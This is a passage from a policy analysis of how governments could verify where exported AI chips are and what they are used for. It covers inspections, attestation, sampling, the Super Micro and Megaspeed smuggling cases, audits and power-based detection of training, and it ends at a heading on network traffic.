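These answers address the accusation that tracking is a backdoor, but part of the security objection still holds, because any firmware that responds to outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. Avellar and Grunewald propose storing the keys in a secure component and limiting its connection to the rest of the chip, which should limit the risk but not eliminate it.

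Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia far more data than a location check requires. A record of workload and power use could show a competitor or a spy when a company was using its chips and how heavily. A government that only wanted to verify location could ask for much less. The self-destructing enclosure is harder to defend against the charge that it is a kill switch. Tampering would trigger it, rather than a command from Washington, but owners might still object because a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip.

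For Nvidia, the commercial risk may matter more than the technical one. If foreign customers distrust chips that report their location, some may buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier, and the United States would have less control than before. In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to study technical feasibility first, warning that the bill could "come at too great a cost". Transformer countered that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale. That gives American suppliers some room to impose conditions, though they will have less if the gap narrows.

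The customers whose trust matters most are in places such as Malaysia, because China can't lawfully buy the most advanced chips. Nvidia has told its foreign neocloud customers to install a tool that reports far more than a timing test would, which makes it harder for the company to argue that customers would never accept such a test.

### When a chip does not reply

An operator can stop a chip from replying by unplugging it, so officials need to decide beforehand how to treat missing replies. If they treated them as proof of diversion, they would accuse many honest companies. Chips fail in ordinary use, a repair to one server would take eight chips offline at once, and a network fault could cut off the whole site. But if missing replies had no consequences, a smuggler could let a diverted chip stop replying and would not need to steal a key or lease a private cable to pass the check.

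It makes sense to treat a chip that stops replying as unaccounted for. The provider would have a fixed time, perhaps a month, to bring the chip back online or prove what had happened to it, for example with the manufacturer's receipt for a failed part. If it did neither, BIS could send an inspector and hold up the provider's next shipment. The latest text of the Chip Security Act is similar in that failing to confirm a chip's location could itself trigger a report.

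A reply that arrives too late to show that the chip is in the permitted area should also count as a missing reply. Otherwise, the provider could avoid the deadline by delaying replies instead of unplugging the chip.

With a one-month deadline, the 45 or so failures expected in Johor each year would leave about four chips unexplained at any time, few enough for one person to follow up by email. Five hundred chips that stopped replying in the same week would look very different from ordinary failures, particularly if the network was working and other chips in the same racks were still replying. A smuggler who took one or two chips a month would be harder to spot, which is another reason to demand the broken chips.

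Nvidia has set a precedent for penalising a customer that prevents a check. After Megaspeed blocked some inspections, Nvidia's general counsel put it on a no-sale list without needing proof of smuggling. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates that decision to June 2025.

Spare chips need a separate arrangement, because a provider may have good reason to keep some switched off for months. The provider could list them as stored and connect a random selection whenever officials asked. Someone would have to check the rest in person at the storeroom.

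## Counting chips in person, and who should do it

A timing test cannot locate chips that are switched off or in storage, so someone has to look at them, or at least at documents or pictures that show where they are. Physical checks can begin at once because they need no new features on the chip, but they take more people than a timing test, and a dishonest holder can prepare for them.

### Following the paperwork

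The least intrusive check is a review of documents. An auditor picks some serial numbers at random and follows each chip through the paperwork that should exist if it travelled from the factory to Johor. This includes the export licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data, the warehouse's record of arrival and the bill of lading, which lists the goods and the parties to the shipment. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading, and compare the check with how certifiers of sustainable commodities trace a product through each of its owners.

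If the invoices show that a reseller sold the Johor provider 10,000 chips but the warehouse signed for only 9,500, the auditor has found a gap without leaving the office. The auditor learns less if the papers match, because a smuggler can forge documents or hide behind a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "low" for this reason. They also doubt that anyone could follow every resale, since small resellers in several countries would have to share their records. They think the method would work best for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers.

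### Visiting the data centre

An on-site inspection checks whether the chips are in the building. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the provider first sends the inspector its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector reads the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compares them with the inventory and BIS's records, and takes photographs stamped with the time and place. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "high" but would reserve it for risky exports because it takes so much labour.

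BIS may not have a good list of a company's chips to bring to an inspection. Its licence and shipping records show how many chips the company has received over the years, not how many it has now, and its general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. But even a rough estimate can help. An inspector who expects 10,000 chips and finds a building with room for 2,000 has a good reason to investigate.

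### How many chips to check

If a share *s* of the chips is wrong, a single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *s*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong chip, that probability has to fall to 5%, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *s*)

If 500 of the 10,000 chips in Johor are missing and something else is in their place, *s* is 0.05 and *n* is 58.4, so the inspector needs 59 checks. If 50 are missing, *s* is 0.005 and the inspector needs 598. An inspector who never checks the same chip twice needs slightly fewer, about 580. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, dividing 3 by the share missing gives a good estimate of the number of checks.

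The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. The same 59 checks would probably expose a 5% gap among 100,000 chips. If each check takes five minutes, one inspector can make 59 in about five hours, but 598 would take about 50 hours, which is more than a working week.

A smuggler might therefore take 50 chips from each of ten data centres instead of 500 from one. Inspectors who visit all ten and make 59 checks at each still have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong chip, but their chance is much lower if they visit only one or two.

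Inspectors also need to spread their checks across many servers, because a smuggler would probably take all eight chips in a server together. If an inspector opens eight random servers and checks all 64 chips, those count as only eight independent checks, and the chance of finding a 500-chip gap is about 34%. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers involves more walking but brings the chance back to 95%.

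All these figures assume the inspector recognises every wrong chip. The table shows what happens if the fakes are good enough that the inspector recognises only one in ten.

| Wrong chips among 10,000 | Checks needed if the inspector recognises all of them | Checks needed if the inspector recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 299 |
| 500 | 59 | 598 |
| 100 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 50 | 598 | about 6,000 |

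If the inspector can't recognise any of the fakes, no sample is large enough. Someone could read all 10,000 labels, match every one to the list and still not notice that 500 chips had been stolen and replaced with fakes.

### The alleged dummy servers

American prosecutors say smugglers tried this kind of deception on both a manufacturer and the US government. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant.

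According to the prosecutors, the men had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as their user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. To hide this, the men allegedly set up thousands of nonworking replicas where the company was supposed to be storing the real servers.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the dummies and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald cite the indictment's allegation that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They therefore want the provider to name its representatives in advance and the inspector to check their credentials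 at the door.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not prove the charges against Liaw or Chang. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. *Super Micro Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market website, says it started that day but reports no verdict.

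If the allegations are true, the boxed servers should have looked suspicious even before anyone examined a label. Servers earn no money until they are installed, so a company that has spent billions of dollars on them would normally want to install them quickly. Prosecutors say the men prepared for questions about this with false leases suggesting that the company had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). An inspector could have asked to visit the data centre named in the lease.

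Smugglers can also use false labels to hide real chips. In a separate case, prosecutors charged a New York man in 2025 with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan". Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment. An inspector who searched that warehouse for boxes marked "Nvidia" might have missed the relabeled chips.

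### Testing a chip that is switched on

Attestation solves much of the label problem. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screening step and using attestation to confirm the result. In Johor, the inspector could do this as follows:

1. Choose a server at random and have the staff switch it on.
2. Disconnect it from every outside network.
3. Connect the inspector's own computer and send one of the chips a new random number.
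4. Check the chip's signature against the public key that the manufacturer filed for that serial number.

A dummy, or a genuine H100 with another chip's sticker, would fail as it would in a remote test. The inspector has to disconnect the server from the network because a dummy could otherwise relay the number to the real chip in Shenzhen. Timing the reply would further protect against this.

With this test, an inspector should recognise almost every wrong chip, unless the smuggler has extracted the keys. The number of checks needed to find a 500-chip gap therefore falls back to 59 signatures, compared with 598 labels if the inspector could recognise a false label only one time in ten.

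The test is slower than reading a sticker, particularly in a warehouse. Staff have to unpack the server, and a machine with eight H100s needs far more power than an ordinary wall socket provides, so the inspector might have to take a few randomly chosen servers to a nearby data centre and watch them throughout the journey. For older chips without a usable key, the inspector can at least check that the machine works and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. Either check might have exposed the alleged dummies.

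### Watching through cameras

A visit shows where the chips are on one day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech way to keep track of them afterward, in which inspectors count the chips once and then install security cameras to make sure none are removed. This could start immediately, but only if the operator let the inspectors in.

Fixed cameras are cheaper than repeated visits, and the operator has to admit outsiders only to install them. However, someone could replace the footage with an old recording or a video made by AI. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras with a built-in key, so that the inspector can verify which device sent the footage. They would also place each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other's recording.

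A signature from the camera doesn't prove that the scene is genuine, however, because a real camera could film a room full of dummies. An inspector also can't tell from the footage alone whether a technician who carries out a server is taking it for repair or to a smuggler, so someone has to compare the footage with the repair records.

Suitable equipment may be hard to buy. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found one ordinary security camera with the necessary digital certificates, but could not confirm that it recorded its location or the time.

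Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions by video link. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, hold up a code the auditor has just made up, or show a chip with a certain serial number. Unpredictable requests make it hard to use a prepared video, though software that alters live video could become good enough to fake the responses. The walkthrough should also begin outside the building and continue without a break, because the employee could otherwise show the auditor a different data centre.

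Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods "medium". These methods would be more convincing if the auditor could send a random number to the chips on screen during the call and check their signatures.

### Calling in a chip at random

BIS could also require holders to send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the holder perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

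Having the holder ship the chip to an office for inspection saves the inspector a journey and lets them examine the chip itself. The holder would use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records would help show where the chip was sent from. BIS could lend the holder a replacement from a reserve. The offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a moved serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few risky places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

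They rate the method "high", which may be generous if the deadline is 48 hours. An H100 fits in hand luggage, and a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. If the Johor provider had diverted 500 of its 10,000 chips, 59 random requests would include only about three of them. A well-organised smuggler could fly those three back, hand them to a courier in Johor and pass the test. A 24-hour deadline would make this much harder, especially if the requests came at irregular times.

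Avellar and Grunewald also expect return requests to add only a small fraction to the chip replacements that data centres already make. The increase could be larger at a single site. The Johor data centre replaces about 45 failed chips a year, so 59 requests would more than double the number its staff had to remove. The estimate is more reasonable for a whole country. If Malaysia had 200,000 such chips, about 900 would fail and be replaced each year, and 59 more replacements would make little difference. Those 59 requests would also be enough to detect the loss of 5% of the national stock.

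### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have combined several of these methods for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, starts with each plant's accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras in tamper-indicating housings film the storage areas. Some sites can also use a "laser curtain", in which laser scanners and cameras together detect movement around a guarded item. Anyone faking the video would also have to keep the scanners from detecting the movement.

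Chips should be easier to account for than uranium. A plant that handles uranium as a powder or liquid can't measure it perfectly, so its books rarely balance exactly, but a data centre can count every chip. Seals would suit the spare chips in a storeroom. After testing a crate of them, an inspector could seal it and check only the seal on the next visit. The test is necessary because a seal wouldn't reveal dummy chips already in the crate. Seals would be less useful on working servers because staff would have to break them for every repair.

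The IAEA's failure in Iraq shows the risk of relying on inspections of known sites. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the agency did not detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's mechanical focus on inspecting individual facilities. Iraq had not declared the activities that mattered. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities.

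A chip inspector who found all 10,000 chips in Johor could make the same mistake by concluding that Malaysia had no smuggling problem. The diverted chips might have gone to a shell company with a warehouse that no inspector knew about. To find such a company, officials would need to compare shipping records, import declarations and ownership filings, and follow up tips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will be effective for many kinds of verification. They might work well against a scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, because the people who obtained, moved and labelled thousands of fake servers could report it.

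Nobody can make an H100 outside Nvidia's supply chain, whereas a country can mine or produce nuclear material that never enters the IAEA's accounts. This gives governments an advantage in tracking chips that the IAEA lacked in Iraq. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore favours tracking chips from the point of manufacture over searching for secret data centres. A registry that began at the factory could show that a chip was missing even if no one found where it went.

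### BIS's authority and resources

BIS is the obvious organisation to carry out inspections because it can demand export records, punish violations and refuse further licences. It already makes end-use checks, in which officials verify a foreign buyer and what it has done with the goods. In its budget submission for 2026, BIS (2025) called these checks a "critical element" of its work.

BIS has few people to make these visits. In June 2025, it had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted money for 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If each of the 12 visited one site a week, they could make about 600 visits a year worldwide. Those visits would have to cover all kinds of controlled goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

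BIS asked for $303 million for 2026 and received $235 million. For 2027 it requested $450 million, including money for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The request also includes a figure of 1,077 positions, which is more likely to be the total staff than an increase. Mondaq describes it as an increase, but the wording in ST&R's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* suggests a total, and GAO counted only 585 funded positions in 2024.

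Congress has not approved the increase. A Senate draft released on 12 November 2026 would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. As of 24 November, the Senate had not passed any of the 2027 spending bills. The government was running on a temporary measure that kept spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, and some wanted to extend the measure and settle the budgets then.

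The 290 new agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), or about $486,000 per post. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost. They might, but an agency that depended on fines would have a reason to favor cases against large, wealthy companies over cases against shell companies with no money.

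Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close the gap between BIS's resources and its duties. The size of that gap is hard to judge because, according to GAO, BIS has no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

### The seller as inspector

Chip designers and server builders are better placed to make frequent checks. They know the serial numbers, can verify the signatures and often send engineers to their customers. They can also refuse to sell to a customer that won't let them in. Besides its site checks, Nvidia plans to hire three compliance and security officers who will report directly to Jensen Huang, according to The Korea Times.

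But sellers also lose money when an inspection finds a problem. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Super Micro's compliance team became concerned as the Southeast Asian company's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds and undermine the review. If the allegation is true, the company's checks gave a useful warning, but people with an interest in the sale were senior enough to overcome it.

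*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws the broader conclusion stated in its title. Super Micro maintains that the men deceived the company too, and that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Either way, relying on the seller alone would be unwise. A simple improvement would be to require compliance staff to tell BIS whenever they put a shipment on hold for fear of diversion, and again when anyone lifts the hold. An executive could still overrule them, but BIS would know that the hold had been lifted.

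### Accredited auditors

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors, who could make many more visits than the agency's own staff. No such system exists yet, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published a detailed proposal for one, which Grunewald helped write.

An independent auditor has no chips to sell, but may want to please whoever pays the fee. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. They also say that one compliance auditor was away "enjoying entertainment paid for" by the company under audit while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers, according to KEYT. In the case of the false Sandkyan labels, Covering Katy News reports that prosecutors charged another man with helping to recruit inspectors and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

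How auditors are chosen and paid may therefore matter more than their qualifications. BIS could randomly assign an auditor to each site and pay a fixed fee from a fund that all chip exporters pay into. The provider then could not choose its auditor, and an auditor would not lose a customer by reporting a problem. BIS could also require auditors to test signatures themselves, since an auditor who accepts photographs adds little to what the provider has already reported.

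BIS would still have to check the auditors. If it repeated one in ten audits, chosen at random, and always detected false reports, an auditor who had approved ten empty warehouses would have about a 65% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9^10). That should deter a firm that expects to earn fees for many years, particularly if one false report ended its accreditation. BIS's small staff would also achieve more this way than by trying to visit every site.

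The three kinds of inspector could share the work. The manufacturer would supply serial numbers and public keys, BIS would choose the chips to test, and auditors would make most of the visits. BIS officers would repeat some of those visits and take over when an auditor found a gap.

### Permission from the host country

American officials would need consent from both Malaysia and the provider to inspect the data centre in Johor. A private auditor may be able to rely on a clause in the sale contract, but Malaysia could still restrict what the auditor collects for a foreign government.

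Singapore has shown that a host country can cooperate with American officials without enforcing American law. In 2025, officials from both countries together inspected the premises of Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and questioned a former executive. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but he does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for possible false declarations under Singaporean law.

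A host government may also need help from American sellers. In November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation to its investigation of server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro said it had been responsive. An inspection agreement could require American sellers to give the host government their shipping records in return for access to the data centres.

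Malaysia might accept such an agreement more readily if its own officials took part. They could accompany the auditors, receive the same results and help decide which firms to accredit. They could also offer a government office where companies would deliver chips for return requests, since a Malaysian company might reasonably object to handing its property to a foreign embassy at a day's notice.

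## Verifying who uses the chips and for what

A data centre can pass every hardware inspection while renting its chips to a customer that US rules forbid. A data centre called A201 is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. It will supply computing to a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, citing The New York Times. The chips would pass every location check because they would never have to leave the building. To find out whether the arrangement was legal, officials would need to examine contracts, company registers and the computing work itself.

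### Checking a customer

A know-your-customer check is a seller's inquiry into who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Exporters already do a basic version, which mostly consists of collecting documents. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough one for risky customers. If the Johor provider applied it to its Singapore tenant, the check would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider collects the tenant's registration number and address, the names of its directors and main shareholders, a chart of its parent companies and subsidiaries, and a statement of what it will use the chips for.
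2. Someone compares these documents with company registers and traces the ownership upwards, in this case to a parent in China.
3. The provider compares the names with US government lists. These include the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, the Treasury's sanctions lists and a list of military end users.
4. The provider looks for red flags, such as an order far too large for the customer's business. It may not avoid them by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans.
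5. The provider signs a form that says what it checked and how it resolved any red flags, and sends it to BIS with the evidence.

Comparing names with lists is the easiest step to automate, but many companies of concern are not on any list. The Affiliates Rule that BIS issued in September 2025 originally extended the restrictions on listed organisations to foreign companies in which they held a combined stake of 50% or more. BIS's two main lists named over 3,000 organisations at the time. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimated that the rule probably raised the number of restricted parties to tens of thousands.

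Companies also have an incentive to keep their stakes just below the threshold in a percentage test. The Affiliates Rule would have covered a subsidiary if two listed companies each owned 25% of it, but not if each owned 24%, although BIS advised caution in such cases. According to The National Law Review, under the November rule on remote access BIS instead expects checks to cover any ownership or control from a restricted country, partly to catch companies that restructure to hide it.

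Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks "medium". Commercial screening platforms may have old or incomplete data, and a chip exporter normally runs its checks before the sale, so it can miss a later change of ownership. A cloud provider is better placed because it bills its tenants regularly and can repeat the checks for as long as they stay.

The accredited auditors who might inspect data centres could also review these checks. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a BIS computer system would compare the forms with export licences and shipping records, and flag any large customer with no form. Without that comparison, a seller could avoid an audit by not reporting the customer.

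### How buyers get around the checks

A shell company that exists mainly to hide someone else can have a genuine registration, a real office and directors with clean records, so a customer identity check can collect accurate documents without revealing who is behind the company. Tracing the ownership helps only if the company register names the real owners, and some registers are hard to consult from abroad.

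If the Singapore tenant rents out its share of the chips, the real users are its customers rather than the company the provider checked. Because the November rule also covers indirect access, the provider would need the tenant's customer list, which the tenant may consider one of its most valuable secrets.

Buyers can also divide an order so that each part looks ordinary. In a separate resale case in Singapore, prosecutors say two companies bought 917 servers from one seller in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That is about 22 servers per transaction. Whether or not anyone divided the purchases to avoid attention, a check that applied only to orders of 100 or more servers would probably have missed most of these transactions. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding up each customer's purchases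 over 12 months instead.

Adding up a customer's purchases at one cloud provider doesn't show the total if the customer rents from several. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The providers would need a common way to identify a customer that used a different subsidiary with each provider, and they would have to reveal something about their business to competitors.

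### Megaspeed

Public records contain several warning signs about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, a digest of news reports compiled with help from AI, summarises the company's business filings. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its owner, Swiftdata, is a Singapore company founded in October 2023 with the same office address and the same two listed officers as Megaspeed.

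7Road is a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed in 2024. The loan went through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral.

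A ninetyfold rise in assets within a year is a good reason to ask who the customers are, but none of these facts shows who used the chips. A loan does not make the lender an owner, and an ownership trace that stopped at Swiftdata would have found a Singapore parent.

Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* gives a timeline from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Combined with the other reports, it allows the following division between the official record and the allegations as of early December 2026:

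| Status | Matter |
|---|---|
| On record | The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. |
| Under investigation | Whether Megaspeed broke US export law, whether it made false declarations in Singapore, and whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips from Malaysia |
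| Alleged | Megaspeed made about $2 billion worth of chips available to Chinese companies remotely, or shipped them to China. |
| Proven in court | No diversion, and the US authorities have disclosed no charges against the company |

The two versions of the allegation have different legal consequences. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence would have broken export rules. It is disputed whether renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies also broke the rules before November, so even a complete list of Megaspeed's customers might not settle whether it broke the law.

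The Entity List entry doesn't settle it either because, as Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out, listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the listing has little practical effect because it omits a designation that covers goods made abroad, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* finds this overstated, because a separate rule already covers those chips and BIS will now normally refuse Megaspeed's licence applications.

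Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. A count could help check the claim that chips went to China, but the firm would need contracts, payment records and login data to check the claim about remote users.

Banks may be able to get some of this information sooner than governments. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and the largest Singaporean banks have asked data-centre clients in Southeast Asia who uses their chips, according to The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, a Russian-language report that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Lenders also froze preparations for a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for the Chinese company ByteDance. A company that needs a loan can't easily refuse to answer, though its bank may be no better than BIS at detecting a false answer.

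### Capacity, computation and purpose

After identifying a tenant, officials may still need to know how it uses the chips. They could measure its capacity (the computing speed it rents), which the 12,000,000-TPP threshold limits. They could also measure its computation (the number of operations the chips carry out over a period). Neither measurement reveals the tenant's purpose, such as ranking products or designing a weapon.

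For computation, Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits. The provider would use its bills and its logs of which chips it assigned to each customer to calculate:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. An H100's peak speed at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations per second, which is its TPP of 15,832 divided by 16. If a tenant runs 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the sum is:

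989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 2,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 operations

The provider would check that the chip-hours in this calculation matched those it had billed, and report each large customer's total to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

The number of chips and the rental period are in the bills, but utilisation is harder to establish. Monitoring software often reports how much of the time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy all day while achieving only 40% of its peak speed. A provider that entered 100% instead of 40% would report 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The auditor also needs to know the number format, because an H100 can perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a standard assumption or estimate the figure from power consumption.

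At 40% utilisation, a tenant with 757 H100s, the most the November threshold allows, could perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is about 50% more than the tenant with 2,000 chips performs in 90 days.

A total count of operations helps enforce a limit on the size of training runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The tenant with 2,000 chips performed about 60% of that many operations in 90 days. To reach 10^25, it would have needed 65% utilisation, which is higher than large training runs usually achieve. An auditor who trusted the records could reasonably conclude that no such run took place on those chips during that period.

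An auditor could apply the same reasoning to a whole data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how an operator could account for enough of its chip-hours to show that too few remained for a forbidden training run. Johor's 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the provider could prove what the chips did for 95% of that time, the remaining 5% would allow about 1.5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. That is well short of 10^25, but someone using the unexplained time every quarter could reach 10^25 in about 19 months.

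The total is no evidence of purpose, because the same 6.2 × 10^24 operations could train a language model, rank products or simulate the weather. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing a stated purpose by comparing it with the customer's known line of business. If the customer says it ranks products for an online shop, an auditor with local knowledge can check whether the shop exists and is large enough to need 2,000 chips.

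They rate this method "low". A determined buyer could acquire a real online shop as a front, and a genuine shop could still use its spare chips at night for something it had not declared.

### Telling training from inference

A power meter might detect the night-time training. In a large training run, the chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) draws power more irregularly because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

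In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was most recognisable when the chip updated the model's weights, which briefly lowered its power use.

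Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed these short updates with ordinary inference. The detector caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the characteristic drop in power. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

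A verifier could use the chip's own power readings instead of installing probes. Gargiulo and Kulp report that Rahman and Tajdari achieved an average accuracy of 98.2% this way across twenty disguises, but only 42.6% against the hardest. The operator's software also reads these values and could replace them with a recording from an innocent job. An external probe is harder to fool, but installing it requires access to the hardware, and someone would probably have to monitor it on site.

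A meter on the data centre's main power supply would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether AI training could be detected from such readings, using simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings per second.

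Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train a model to the same standard.

Observing for a whole day also reduces false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. With a full day of observations, Kimpson and colleagues could set the rate at 0.1% per day. Officials monitoring 100 honest data centres would then investigate about one false alarm every ten days.

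The method has not yet been tested on real data from a large facility. In the simulation, one job used about 90% of the computing power, whereas the Johor tenant rents less than half of the chips, so its neighbours' signals could mask its own. A meter on the tenant's own racks would be more useful. Other workloads with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector.

Correctly detecting that a tenant in Johor is training a model might not reveal a violation. The tenant is allowed to run a commercial recommender system if it meets the conditions of the exemption, and such systems need training too. A power trace that shows training doesn't by itself distinguish a recommender system from a language model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the more relevant problem of whether a chip's current matches the work its operator declared.

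### Network traffic

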